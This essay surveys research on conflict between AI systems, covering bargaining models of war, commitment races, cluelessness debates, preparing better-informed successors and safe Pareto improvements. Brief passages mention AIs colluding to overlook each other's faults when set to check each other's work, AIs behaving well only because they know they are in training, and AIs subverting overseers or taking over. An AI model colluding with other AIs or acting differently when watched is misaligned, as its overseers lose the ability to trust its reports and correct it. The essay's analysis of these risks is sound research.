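# Research on AI conflict as preparation for better-informed decision-makers

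## AI conflict and why the effect of interventions is hard to judge

AI conflict is harmful conflict between AI systems, or between people acting through them. It includes wars, threats that someone carries out, and failed bargaining that leaves the parties worse off. Researchers mostly study it with future systems in mind, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. They usually consider a world in which several such systems with different goals control things worth fighting over. The worst cases they consider are wars that end civilisation or lead to something worse than extinction.

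Research on AI conflict draws on game theory and the study of war. Its central problem is that many measures that might prevent AI conflict might also cause it, or do some other harm of the same size, and nobody has a tested way of telling which. One proposed response is to leave the choice of measures to people who will know more, and to prepare them now. Judging that response requires knowing how AI conflict could arise and why the effect of an intervention is so hard to predict.

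### Why capable systems might fight

War destroys things, so it is odd that two intelligent parties would ever fight instead of agreeing on a settlement. Suppose two AIs dispute a resource of 100 units. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 40 units (the figures are only for illustration). Each can then expect 30 units from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 30, such as 50 and 50 or 35 and 65.

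One cause of conflict is private information. Suppose the first AI knows it would win a war four times out of five, while the second believes the odds are even. The first expects to get 48 of the 60 units that would survive a war. The second thinks the first should expect only 30, so it considers an offer of 40 generous, but the first turns it down. The first could announce its strength, but a weak AI would make the same announcement, and proving its strength might require revealing its weapons or plans.

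Another cause is a failure of commitment. If one party is growing stronger, both might like a lasting deal, but the rising party cannot guarantee that it will keep the deal once it is the stronger side. The other side may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard bargaining model of war to conflict between AGI and humanity, and finds both causes especially likely in such a conflict. AI capabilities are hard to measure, humans cannot easily interpret the systems, and the two sides analyse information differently.

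Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni analyzed the causes of conflict between AIs in a sequence of posts that includes *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group. In their analysis, agents that can prove what they know and bind themselves to their promises can avoid some kinds of conflict, including those caused by private information. But early in a contest between several AIs, it could be risky for any of them to adopt the technology that would make them trustworthy, and there may be computational limits on how far one complex program can verify another.

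Even with perfect honesty and perfect promises, two causes of conflict would remain. The first is miscoordination, where each party settles on a reasonable position but the positions are incompatible. The second is a preference for conflict itself, such as spite. If two AIs divide the same 100 units and each values a unit of the other's loss as highly as a unit of its own gain, an even split is worth 0 to each. War is also worth 0 to each, since 30 minus 30 is 0, and an uneven split is worth less than 0 to one of them. No deal is then better than war for both AIs, and no amount of disclosure would change that.

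An AI can become spiteful without anyone designing it to be. If developers train several systems in a shared environment and keep whichever scores highest, each system can improve its chances by lowering the others' scores. It may then retain a preference for doing so.

### Two demands for 60%

AIs may be more prone to miscoordination than people are. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's research plan for the Center, gives the simplest case. Two AIs contest some resource. Each can make a credible commitment, a binding policy that the other can verify, by building a successor agent that must follow auditable instructions. Each can instruct its successor to demand 60% of the resource. But some time passes between one AI locking in its policy and the other verifying it, so both may lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done. The demands then add up to 120%, and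 neither successor can back down.

In the war example, an AI might take such a gamble because a locked demand for 60 succeeds against a flexible opponent, which concedes because the 40 it gets is better than the 30 it expects from war. Two flexible AIs split evenly, while two locked AIs fight. Let *p* be the probability that an AI assigns to its opponent having locked in 60.

- Locking in yields 60 if the opponent is flexible and 30 if it is not, which averages 60 − 30*p*.
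- Staying flexible yields 50 or 40, which averages 50 − 10*p*.

Locking in yields more on average whenever *p* is below one half. If two AIs each put *p* at 0.4, both will lock in expecting 48 units each, but each will get 30 on average.

Neither AI has made an arithmetic error. Knowing the true odds would help somewhat, but it would not remove the problem. This game has an equilibrium in which each AI locks in half the time and neither can gain by changing its strategy. War then breaks out in a quarter of encounters, and the average encounter destroys 10 of the 100 units.

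The hurry to commit comes from the advantage of going first. *The Commitment Races problem* compares the situation to Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. Whoever commits early can shape what it makes sense for everyone else to do later. So an AI has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully or looked at what the others are doing, which is when mistakes of the 60% kind are easiest to make.

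DiGiovanni doubts that adding an escape clause to a commitment is enough to fix the problem. With such a clause, an AI would demand 60% unless the other AI turned out to have made an incompatible demand. But the AI may reason that if others can see it will back down when demands clash, they will exploit this by making high demands, which gives it a motive to leave the clause out.

An AI can also contribute to this kind of conflict without making a high demand. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI insists on 50% no matter what, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. The first AI is being fair by most people's standards, but its refusal to accept less than 50% is part of what triggers the device.

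### When technical work could make a difference

The possibility of conflict between AIs is not enough to justify research on it. According to the 2022 sequence from the Center on Long-Term Risk, technical work specific to conflict makes a difference only if two conditions hold. The first is that AIs clever enough to fight such a war would not be clever enough to avoid it. The second is that the general effort to make AI do what people want would not prevent it.

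The first condition is that AGIs won't always avoid conflict, even though it destroys things people value. There might be no outcome that all the AIs involved would prefer to conflict, as with the spiteful pair above. Or such an outcome might exist, but the AIs fail to reach it because they have developed the abilities needed to fight without those needed to settle.

The second condition concerns intent alignment, meaning that an AI is trying to do what its overseers want. Work on conflict adds something if intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for preventing conflict that the overseers would not endorse on reflection. The sequence does not address conflict that the overseers do want, which is a problem of human motives. Alignment might be insufficient even though an aligned AI ought to consult its overseers before doing anything drastic. The AI could have committed itself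 too early for consultation to matter, it could have unintentionally distorted the overseers' judgement, or a catastrophe could have left nobody to consult. Alignment might be unnecessary because training could affect how spiteful even a misaligned AI becomes. Developers could influence this without predicting the AI's goals in detail, perhaps just by not rewarding it for beating rivals early in training, before it starts to behave well merely because it knows that it is in training.

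Both conditions seem fairly easy to meet in principle, but Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni acknowledge the limits of showing that something is possible. They expect real disagreement to be about quantities, such as how likely the various scenarios are and how much a given intervention would change them. Some of the interventions they consider would improve AIs' ability to cooperate, for example through schemes for auditing each other or methods for avoiding incompatible commitments. Others would help AIs understand what their overseers want in a negotiation, correcting for known human errors such as assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Still others would shape what AIs want, mainly by avoiding training environments that select for spite.

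### How an intervention can change sign

It is hard to judge whether each of these interventions would do more good than harm, although they all sound helpful.

The ability to make credible commitments can make conflict either less or more likely. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two parties does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. If the parties can read each other's commitments, each can commit to cooperating if and only if the other has made the same commitment. Neither can then profit by cheating, because the other would no longer cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this idea to private information in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, where agents reveal what they know depending on what the other side commits to. Better commitment technology therefore removes two of the causes of war described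 above. But it also lets two AIs each lock in a demand for 60%, and it lets one AI make believable threats against another.

Suppose the parties gain 10 units from the technology in every Prisoner's Dilemma and lose an average of 10 in every dispute over how to divide something. Its overall effect is then positive if AIs face more dilemmas than disputes and negative if they face fewer. That ratio depends on a future economy or balance of power that nobody has observed, and the technology itself would change it.

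Interventions on the demands themselves run into a similar difficulty. Teach an AI to ask for more, and incompatible demands become likelier. Teach it to ask for less, and others can exploit it, which is bad news if the exploiter has worse goals. (DiGiovanni's agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, changes to the way parties bargain that are meant to leave none of them worse off whatever their original strategies were.)

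AIs that are better at cooperating with each other may also be better at colluding against humans. For example, a company might have two AI systems check each other's work. This protects the company only if the two don't agree to overlook each other's faults, and they could use a reliable device for conditional promises to make such an agreement. The 2022 sequence acknowledges this danger and notes that it belongs in any overall assessment, but does not analyze it. This is a large gap, since the harm could fall on everyone while the benefit goes to the bargaining AIs.

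*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) uses Anni Leskelä's distinction between outcome robustness and implementation robustness. An intervention has outcome robustness if the change it aims at would be an improvement, and implementation robustness if it would bring about that change without shifting something else that matters as much. The implementation robustness of commitment technology is in doubt because it may increase the conflict it was meant to prevent. Collusion puts the outcome robustness of promoting peace between AIs in doubt, because the AIs could make peace at people's expense.

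DiGiovanni's worked example is AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. Control research could make AIs less likely to permanently disempower humanity, but it could also make companies complacent or speed up the development of dangerous systems. DiGiovanni suggests it could lower the probability that such AIs take over and then colonise space by up to two percentage points, or raise it by up to one. DiGiovanni admits to inventing these numbers, and uses them to make the point that no evidence supports a narrower range.

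### Uncertainty, cluelessness and unawareness

The standard way to decide under uncertainty is to calculate an action's expected value by listing the possible outcomes, multiplying the value of each by its probability, and adding up the results. If a treatment cures a patient nine times in ten and does equal harm one time in ten, its expected value is positive, so a doctor has good reason to use it even without knowing how a given patient will respond. In cases of ordinary uncertainty like this one, the possible outcomes are clear, and so is the way to trade them off.

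Cluelessness is a different condition, in which someone has no justified view on which of two actions has the better total consequences. The relevant kind is what the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls complex cluelessness, in which there are substantial reasons to think that one action is systematically better, substantial reasons to think that the other is, and no clear way to weigh them. Commitment technology looks like a case of complex cluelessness.

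Unawareness, one source of cluelessness, means not having conceived of some possible consequences, or having conceived of them only coarsely. "The AIs reach a settlement" is a coarse description because it covers both futures in which humans flourish alongside the AIs and futures in which the AIs have divided up everything humans own. An expected value calculation that gives it a single value skips the difficult work of weighing these futures. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem and wanted to protect humanity from asteroids and pandemics might well conclude that it was best to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Their calculation would not assign even a low probability to misalignment, which could reverse that conclusion.

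How much unawareness matters depends on the goal. Someone eating a sandwich is also unaware of many things, but they understand sandwiches, and eating them has usually turned out well. The difficulty is acute for impartial altruists, who want to give weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant in space and time. The consequences that matter to them include what happens after superintelligent systems appear, which nobody understands well or has past experience of.

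### Expected value as a range

If the evidence does not single out a number, one option is to use an imprecise expected value, which is a range. DiGiovanni's 2025 essay describes how to construct it. One first lists the hypotheses one is aware of, plus a catch-all for everything else, then lists more specific scenarios within each hypothesis and gives each scenario a value. Since nothing settles how likely the scenarios are, one keeps every set of probabilities consistent with the evidence. Each set gives its own expected value, and together these values form the range.

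DiGiovanni illustrates the step about probabilities with two scenarios, weighted either 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse. The same weights can be used for the commitment case. Suppose AIs mostly use the new technology to cooperate in one scenario, worth +10, and mostly use it to lock in clashing demands in the other, worth −10.

| Weight on cooperation | Weight on clashing demands | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
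| 0.8 | 0.2 | +6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −6 |

If every weighting between these two is also admissible, the expected value of developing the technology ranges from −6 to +6. Doing nothing is worth 0. According to DiGiovanni, one strategy is better than another if and only if it has the higher expected value under every admissible set of probabilities. Developing the technology has a higher expected value than doing nothing under some sets and a lower one under others, so the two are incomparable.

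Two options can be incomparable without being equally good. If the technology and doing nothing were equally good, any small bonus added to the technology would make it better. But a bonus of 1 unit changes the interval to −5 to +7, which still contains zero, so the two options remain incomparable. The rule can still rank options whose intervals overlap almost completely, because it compares them under each set of probabilities separately. The technology with the bonus is better than the technology without it because it comes out 1 unit ahead under every set.

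DiGiovanni interprets the interval as meaning that the evidence and one's principles of reasoning don't determine a single figure. If it instead expressed doubt about a true figure inside it, one could take the midpoint, which is 0 here, and a bonus of 1 would decide the matter. DiGiovanni rejects this approach because averaging the weights means picking one set of probabilities, with no more reason for it than for its neighbours. Much of the dispute that follows is about whether this is right.

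### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, an essay published that June, restates the case as an argument with three premises.

Under the *normative premise*, preferring action A to action B for impartial altruistic reasons requires grounds for expecting that an idealised version of oneself, able to take every possible consequence into account, would assign A the higher expected value. Without such grounds, the preference is arbitrary, even if A seems good by some rule of thumb.

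According to the *conceptual premise*, A and B are incomparable for someone whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, because they have no argument for expecting the idealised verdict to be A, B, or a tie. DiGiovanni divides this premise into two claims, one against representing the value of actions by precise numbers and one against the weaker idea that a person should always be able to have a best guess.

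The *empirical premise* is that people's understanding of consequences really is that coarse, for any pair of actions. DiGiovanni supports it partly by pointing out that people who try to improve the long-run future keep finding considerations that reverse their conclusions. For example, early warnings about AGI must have seemed clearly good to the people who gave them, but they may have encouraged others to found the companies now competing to build it.

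If all three premises hold, nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. People can still act on other grounds, such as honesty, compassion and loyalty to friends. But researchers could no longer justify working on AI conflict by saying that it makes the future better on the whole, which is the reason many of them would give.

DiGiovanni concedes that the empirical premise is not purely factual, because how much imprecision a body of evidence calls for is partly a question about rationality. The premise is also much broader than a researcher on AI conflict needs. A researcher can believe that most actions can be compared without difficulty and still find that there are serious arguments for and against commitment technology, with no agreed way to weigh them.

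### Objections and replies

**Unknown effects cancel out.** On this view, if nobody has any idea which way the unforeseen consequences point, it is natural to treat harm and benefit as equally likely and decide based on the foreseeable effects. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher William MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares for versions of this argument. The reply is that not knowing the direction is not evidence of exact balance. Suppose someone starts by assuming exact balance, then learns that cooperation research might help AIs collude. That should change their view of what else they may have missed. There may be more hidden harms of the same type, or they may notice harms more readily than benefits. They have no precise way to adjust for this, so they cannot expect the adjustment to be exactly zero.

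A reader, Robi Rahman, answered that this is good news because, if new discoveries show which way our estimates err, we can correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni responded that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions, and that their net effect is unclear. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it will persuade only those who accept the earlier claim that conflicting reasons with no clear weights should produce a range instead of a compromise figure.

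Good forecasters do better than chance on complicated political questions without tracing every causal path. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, Lewis argues that the same kind of thinking should give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions tend to be better. Even a guess slightly better than chance seems enough to favor one action over another.

DiGiovanni grants that the forecasting record is some evidence. But it comes from questions about human behaviour over a few years, where forecasters know the forces at work and learn how their predictions turned out. Nobody has scored a forecast about the total consequences of an action. This weak evidence must therefore be weighed together with everything else, including possible bias in which considerations occur to people, and explicit models whose results vary from positive to negative. If the range of estimates runs from −6 to +6, shifting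 it by half a unit still leaves zero well inside it. The reply seems strong for AI conflict, since the forecasts would concern negotiations between kinds of agent that do not yet exist. It is weaker for questions about present systems, such as whether a certain training method makes them more spiteful, because an experimenter can check the guess.

Soares and a writer named Bergman object that nobody can suspend judgement in practice. Declining to act is a choice, and so is tossing a coin, so everyone ends up ranking their options. The reply is that having to choose doesn't give a person reason to think their choice is better. Someone who must take one of two sealed boxes might take the nearer one because it is nearer, without any grounds for thinking its contents are better. Similarly, a person may work on AI conflict because they are good at it, or because they promised to, without being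 able to claim that the work improves the world on balance. The reply succeeds against this form of the objection, but it gives little comfort to those who wanted an impartial reason to do the work.

The argument may also prove too much. Ngo observes that people also deal with ordinary problems using crude models with many blind spots, and nobody calls them clueless. DiGiovanni answers that options become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse picture. On this view, that is true of decisions about the fate of everyone who will ever live, but not of decisions about a sandwich. The threshold is principled enough, but it takes judgement to apply, and many decisions about AI lie somewhere between these two examples.

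*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West 2026) also disputes this picture, by treating unawareness as a shortage of computation. A person may know all the relevant facts and still not have had time to work out what follows from them. In West's model, a person can bound and estimate their remaining unawareness, and so keep deliberating until it is tolerable. This describes part of the problem well, because researchers could in principle have worked out much of what they have learned about commitment races from game theory that already existed. It is harder to see how the model would handle facts that no amount of reflection could supply, such as how the first AGIs will bargain.

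West's essay was an entry in a competition for critiques of the case for cluelessness, which the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, held in August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition received 76 essays and that Elliott Thornley won first prize. The judges saw promise in the winning entries but said that their minds had not significantly changed, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. Their verdict is weak evidence that the case for cluelessness is sound, because DiGiovanni and Clifton were two of the three judges, but it does suggest that no simple refutation had gone unnoticed.

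People who prefer precise numbers still face the practical difficulty. They might assign commitment technology an expected value of +0.5 and conclude that it is worth developing. But if that estimate is the small difference between a large possible benefit and a large possible harm, the next consideration someone raises may well make it negative. They therefore have a strong reason to look for such considerations before acting, or to leave the decision to someone who has already found them.

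DiGiovanni is slightly open to the same hope. When a reader asked whether humans would always be clueless, DiGiovanni answered that people could plausibly compare some actions if they had much more evidence and better-developed concepts, but that getting there seems really hard. The June essay also describes a position somebody might hold, that cautious steps such as saving resources until the situation is clearer could be justified even if direct interventions are not. DiGiovanni does not hold this position, arguing that the effects of preparing for later are themselves too uncertain to weigh.

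## The argument for preparing better-informed successors

Some writers argue that people can usefully prepare for a decision they cannot yet make, though DiGiovanni doubts this. The idea is older than most work on AI conflict. Even if nobody today can tell whether commitment technology would do more good than harm, somebody may be able to tell later. The best use of effort now may then be to develop concepts, tools and expertise for successors, meaning whoever decides later with more information. They could be today's researchers in ten years, other people, or teams working with AI. Giving successors knowledge, skill, money or influence instead of intervening directly is called capacity building.

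The argument has five premises:

1. Successors will know more than today's researchers about how AI systems bargain and fight.
2. Work done now will make the successors' choices better than they would otherwise have been.
3. Successors will want outcomes that today's researchers would also consider good.
4. They will still be able to act once they know enough.
5. The other effects of the work are small compared with the improvement in the successors' choices.

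If all five premises hold, a researcher can do some good without knowing whether any particular intervention is good. Each premise could fail while the others hold. For example, successors might know much more about AI conflict but have worked it all out for themselves, and then today's research would have achieved nothing.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument grew out of the more general problem of how to improve the far future without knowing what would improve it. In *The best reason to give later*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2013) gave donors a reason to save their money that didn't depend on interest rates. He thought there was a very good chance that the best opportunities they could identify in the near future would be better than the best they could identify that year.

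Christiano's *We can probably influence the far future* (2014) turned this into a reply to sceptics who thought that nobody could predictably affect the far future. Even if nobody can do so now, somebody may well be able to have a lasting and predictable influence later. Anything done today that makes people better able to use that opportunity, such as investing money, would then have a predictable long-term effect. *The Long-Term Future*, an introduction to the subject on the effective altruism movement's website, makes the same case for research.

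This reply holds only if the people who get the opportunity use it well. Christiano had discussed that condition in *Influencing the Far Future* (2013), written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If people will create the greatest problems of the future, making them more capable is useful only if their ability to solve problems grows faster than their ability to create them. That could happen because some abilities are more useful for solving problems than for creating them, or because the help goes to communities that mostly solve them. If most people roughly share the goals of the person helping them, bad outcomes will mostly result from mistakes, so better reasoning should make the future better.

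This argument applies to some causes of AI conflict better than others. It applies well when two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of what they are dividing, since neither wanted the war that follows. Conflict caused by spite is a poor fit, because a spiteful decision-maker who understands conflict better is more dangerous.

Brian Tomasik (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, using the example of seat belts. Seat belts save lives, but the survivors eat many chickens and fish. Safer cars also encourage driving, which means more parking lots and so fewer wild animals living short, painful lives on that land. But more driving also means more emissions and perhaps more political instability. Whether seat belts seem good overall changes as each effect is considered, and there is no obvious place to stop.

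Under the heading "Punting to the future", Tomasik argues that people have basically no choice but to leave such questions to better-equipped generations. Socrates could not have found out whether the Higgs boson exists, but he could have encouraged people to think about intellectual topics in general, which would have helped eventually. Similarly, an altruist in 1800 who tried to pick the issue that would matter most centuries later would almost certainly have picked the wrong one. Promoting peace, philosophical reflection and good institutions would have been safer.

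The example from 1800 is a problem for research on AI conflict, because AI conflict is a specific issue and Tomasik doubts that people today would do much better at picking issues more than a few decades ahead. Researchers can answer that AI conflict may be closer than that. They can also cite Tomasik's own view that working on a concrete problem may draw more people into careful thought than telling them that careful thought is important. Neither answer shows that a specialist literature on bargaining between AIs would help successors more than general wisdom would, so the case for that literature has to rest on its contents.

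Tomasik is more worried about the successors' values than about their intelligence. Competition will probably make future decision-makers intelligent, but no similar pressure will make them care about what people care about now. Tomasik therefore wants to pass on values in broad outline, without fixing them so firmly that successors cannot correct them. People with unusual values have more reason to worry, though Tomasik thinks even they would probably gain from a wiser future, since wiser majorities should be more willing to compromise with them.

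In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk given in Oxford, Nick Bostrom (2014) used the analogy of a walker crossing a forest with a map and compass. The walker can adjust the route and the weight of the pack, but neither helps if the compass needle has come loose. Bostrom calls a discovery that overturns a plan instead of refining it a crucial consideration. He suggests that people who suspect they are missing some avoid irrevocable steps, invest in analysis, and build up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely. He admits that another crucial consideration could show that even this last suggestion was wrong.

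Another of Bostrom's examples shows why capacity has to mean more than efficiency. A secretary in a computer science department sets up a mailing list that saves everybody a little time. If the main effect is that the department contributes to AI slightly sooner, leaving less time to prepare for it, the mailing list may have made the world worse in expectation. How people are inclined to use their abilities matters as well as how much ability they have.

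Greaves and MacAskill make the argument most explicitly in a section on "meta" options in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They imagine a case in which, on present information, no attempt to improve the far future is expected to do more good than the best ways of helping people now. With enough further information, however, at least one such attempt would very probably turn out to be much better. Funding research to identify that attempt could then have greater expected benefits than any direct intervention, provided that later governments or philanthropists pay attention to the results.

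The society could also save its money in a fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity appears. Future governments might misuse the fund, but Greaves and MacAskill think writing its mission into the constitution would reduce the risk and compound returns would make up for the remaining risk. They conclude that someone who thinks the far future cannot be influenced must also be nearly certain that no good option will ever arise and that research could not discover one.

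This argument is a strong reply to the claim that nothing anyone does will make a noticeable difference. It is weaker against the claim that actions make a large difference in an unknown direction, since research is an action too. It also assumes that more information would very probably identify a good intervention. Nobody has shown this for AI conflict, and the effect of commitment technology may remain unclear until AIs are already using it.

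### High-footprint and low-footprint preparation

These writers recommend quite different activities as capacity building, and DiGiovanni sorts them into two clusters. High-footprint capacity building includes building movements, promoting values, trying to make civilisation wiser, and gaining influence over how companies and governments develop AI. Low-footprint capacity building includes saving money, making contact with a few influential people who have very similar priorities, and doing research and sharing it selectively.

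People build movements because they expect the future to go better if more of those with power share their goals. Saving and quiet research rest on a more modest claim, that people with more money or information should make better choices as long as getting it changes little else. The assumption that side effects are small is more plausible for saving and quiet research than for movement building. Someone who founds a movement to prevent AI conflict may draw attention to AI as a source of military power, and may bring in people whose views the founder cannot control. Private research seems less likely to do either.

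Research on AI conflict can belong to either cluster. A proof about when two AIs can safely verify each other's commitments has a low footprint while only a handful of researchers discuss it. The footprint grows if they publish the proof, teach it to students, or persuade an AI company to change how it trains its systems. Building expertise almost inevitably has a high footprint, since it involves recruiting people who will have their own careers and opinions.

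Successors can use research on AI conflict only if it reaches them, but the more widely it circulates, the more side effects it is likely to have, including use by adversaries. The argument best supports careful research shared with the people likely to need it, which is hard to do because nobody knows yet who those people will be.

### Quasi-option value

Economists studied a similar problem long before the debate about the far future. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a piece of wilderness when development would be irreversible and more information about its consequences was expected. They showed that the prospect of learning more adds value to leaving the land alone for now, and they called this added value quasi-option value.

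Suppose clearing a forest will prove to be worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4 (illustrative numbers). If the owner will learn nothing more, clearing it has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20, whether the owner does it now or later. If the owner will learn the true value next year, the better choice is to wait and clear the forest only if the value is +100. This yields +100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an expected value of 60. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 20 to 60, so the quasi-option value is 40.

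Acting now can be the right choice even when quasi-option value is positive. If clearing the forest now, but not later, also brought in a certain profit of 50, clearing it now would be worth 70 and waiting would still be worth 60. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stressed this point in reply to an economist who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation. In their account, it works like a tax on irreversible development that corrects the decision of an owner who would otherwise ignore the chance to learn, and some projects are still worth doing despite the tax.

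The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a book on cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions that must all hold for there to be anything to gain from delay: the consequences are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting makes it possible to learn. The chapter adds that waiting can be irreversible too. A government that postpones spending on climate change until the science improves keeps its money, but the planet warms in the meantime. Delay over AI conflict has the same drawback, since a war that an early intervention would have prevented is as hard to undo as a bad intervention. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* observes that irreversibility is a matter of degree. Delay can gradually reduce the benefits of an action without ruling it out.

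The few attempts to measure quasi-option value and related quantities have given mixed results. The OECD chapter describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa and found that the cost of giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of the average amount respondents would pay. We can't infer much about AI from either result, but together they suggest that the value of waiting depends heavily on the case.

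Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get through separate research from information they can get only by going ahead with the development. A biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down, but an oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil. The case for taking some action now is stronger when people can get the information only by acting.

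Research can probably answer only some questions about AI conflict in advance. Theorists can study commitment races on paper, and experimenters can put present AI systems into bargaining games, without giving any powerful AI new commitment technology. But people may have to introduce the technology to learn how such an AI would use it when the stakes are real. The argument for preparing successors is strongest for questions that research can answer in advance. For the rest, a small, reversible trial might be better than further study.

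Quasi-option value supports only part of the argument for preparing successors. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that it is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole. An owner who leaves a forest standing can still decide later whether to cut it down, and one who also pays for a survey improves that later decision. Research to prepare successors is like the survey, and researchers need a reason to do it because successors might learn enough without it.

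### A worked example

This example, again with illustrative numbers, separates the value of leaving a decision to successors from the value of helping them make it. An intervention yields +100 in good states of the world and −100 in bad ones, while not intervening yields 0. The intervention could be commitment technology, with cooperation as the good state and clashing demands as the bad one. The probability of a good state is *p*, and the evidence allows any value from 0.3 to 0.7.

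Acting now has an expected value of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. This ranges from −40 to +40, so acting now and doing nothing are incomparable.

Now suppose that a successor will investigate which state the world is in, and that the investigation gives the correct answer with probability *q*, whichever state it is. The successor intervenes if the answer is "good" and does nothing otherwise. Two of the four possible cases then contribute something:

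- The state is good and the successor recognises it. This has probability *pq* and yields +100.
- The state is bad and the successor mistakes it for good. This has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) and yields −100.

In the other two cases the successor does nothing, so they contribute 0. The expected value is therefore 100*pq* − 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 100(*p* + *q* − 1).

At *q* = 0.9, this ranges from +20 to +60. The successor's decision has a positive expected value under every admissible probability, although acting now does not. Suppose that the successor's accuracy would be 0.8 without the present research and 0.9 with it:

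| Probability of a good state | Acting now | Successor with accuracy 0.8 | Successor with accuracy 0.9 | Gain from the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −40 | +10 | +20 | +10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +30 | +40 | +10 |
| 0.7 | +40 | +50 | +60 | +10 |

The research adds 10 whatever *p* is. It makes the successor 10 percentage points more likely to collect the 100 if the state is good, and 10 percentage points less likely to lose 100 if the state is bad. People who disagree about how likely the good state is can therefore still agree on the value of the research.

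This result also satisfies DiGiovanni's strict rule for comparing strategies. The range with the research (20 to 60) overlaps heavily with the range without it (10 to 50), but the research adds 10 under every admissible probability.

Leaving the decision to the successor beats acting now by 100(*q* − *p*), which is positive for every admissible *p* only if the successor's accuracy, *q*, is above 0.7. The same threshold applies for the policy to beat doing nothing for every admissible *p*. A successor who is right 60% of the time would do better than chance, but the expected value of following their judgement would range from −10 to +30, depending on *p*. Knowing a little more than people do today is therefore not enough to make the successor's judgement the better choice across the whole range of disagreement about *p*.

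### What the example assumes

Some assumptions affect only the size of the gain. If the loss in the bad state is 300 instead of 100, raising the accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 produces a gain of 10*p* + 30(1 − *p*), which ranges from 16 to 24. The gain now depends on the disputed probability, but the research is still beneficial for every value of it. If there is only a 50% chance that the successor can still act, the gain falls from 10 to 5.

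The assumption that accuracy improves equally in both states is more important. If researchers mostly study how commitment technology helps AIs cooperate, a successor who learns from them might recognise good states 95% of the time instead of 80%, but become overconfident and recognise bad states only 70% of the time instead of 80%. The research then changes the expected value by 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which ranges from −2.5 to +7.5. It could therefore raise or lower the expected value, even though it improves the successor's average accuracy across the two states. Research on how interventions fail guards against this, and the argument gives some reason to do that research first.

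The example also assumes that the successor follows the result of the investigation with or without the research. Suppose instead that, without the research, the investigation would have been no better than a coin toss, so the successor would have ignored it and done nothing. If the research raises the accuracy to 0.6 and the successor begins to trust the result, the expected value moves from 0 to between −10 and +30. It can be negative because a modest improvement in knowledge can give the successor the confidence to act before they know enough.

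The successor must also have the right aims. A successor who wanted to cause harm would intervene when the investigation pointed to a bad state. Each improvement in accuracy that would gain 10 with a well-meaning successor would then lose 10, again whatever *p* is.

Finally, the example counts only the research's effect on accuracy. A side effect that could do more than 10 in harm, such as drawing capable people into building the technology, would be enough to make the total negative, so the value of the research would again depend on an uncertain quantity, the probability of that side effect. The change in accuracy is also uncertain, because the figures of 0.8 and 0.9 are invented and nobody has measured how often people judge the total effect of such an intervention correctly. But researchers can at least begin to test on small cases whether a concept helps people judge bargaining problems,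 which is more than anyone can do for *p*.

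## What present research can pass on

Research on AI conflict can leave successors with concepts, tools and trained people. A concept such as the commitment race helps them notice a danger they might otherwise miss. A tool, such as an algorithm or a test for AI systems, saves them some work. Trained people know things that nobody has written down, including which ideas have already failed.

The most developed work is on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to bargaining that leave no party worse off. Researchers have produced a definition, several theorems, some algorithms and a set of experiments, but some of these are more ready for a successor to use than others.

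### What makes an improvement safe

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Whether a deal meets this standard depends on what would have happened without it. Consider again the two AIs that dispute 100 units, each with an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 40. If they would otherwise fight, each expects to get 30, so an even split is better for both. But an AI that expects its opponent to give in to a demand for 60 would expect to do worse by accepting 50. If both AIs expect this, no split of the 100 units can give each of them the 60 it expects.

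An SPI avoids this disagreement. Suppose the AIs make the same demands they would have made anyway, but agree to simulate the war and honour the result if those demands clash. The winner of the simulated war gets 100 units, while the winner of a real war would get 60. The loser gets nothing in either case. If the demands don't clash, the agreement changes nothing. Each AI can therefore see that the agreement will not hurt it, however the two bargain.

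DiGiovanni defines an SPI in terms of programs, which are policies that determine what each party does in light of the others' policies. Let **p** be the list of programs the parties will follow, and let *f* transform it into a new list, *f*(**p**). Then *f* is an SPI if, for every **p** in some set of possible lists, every party gets at least as high a payoff from *f*(**p**) as from **p**.

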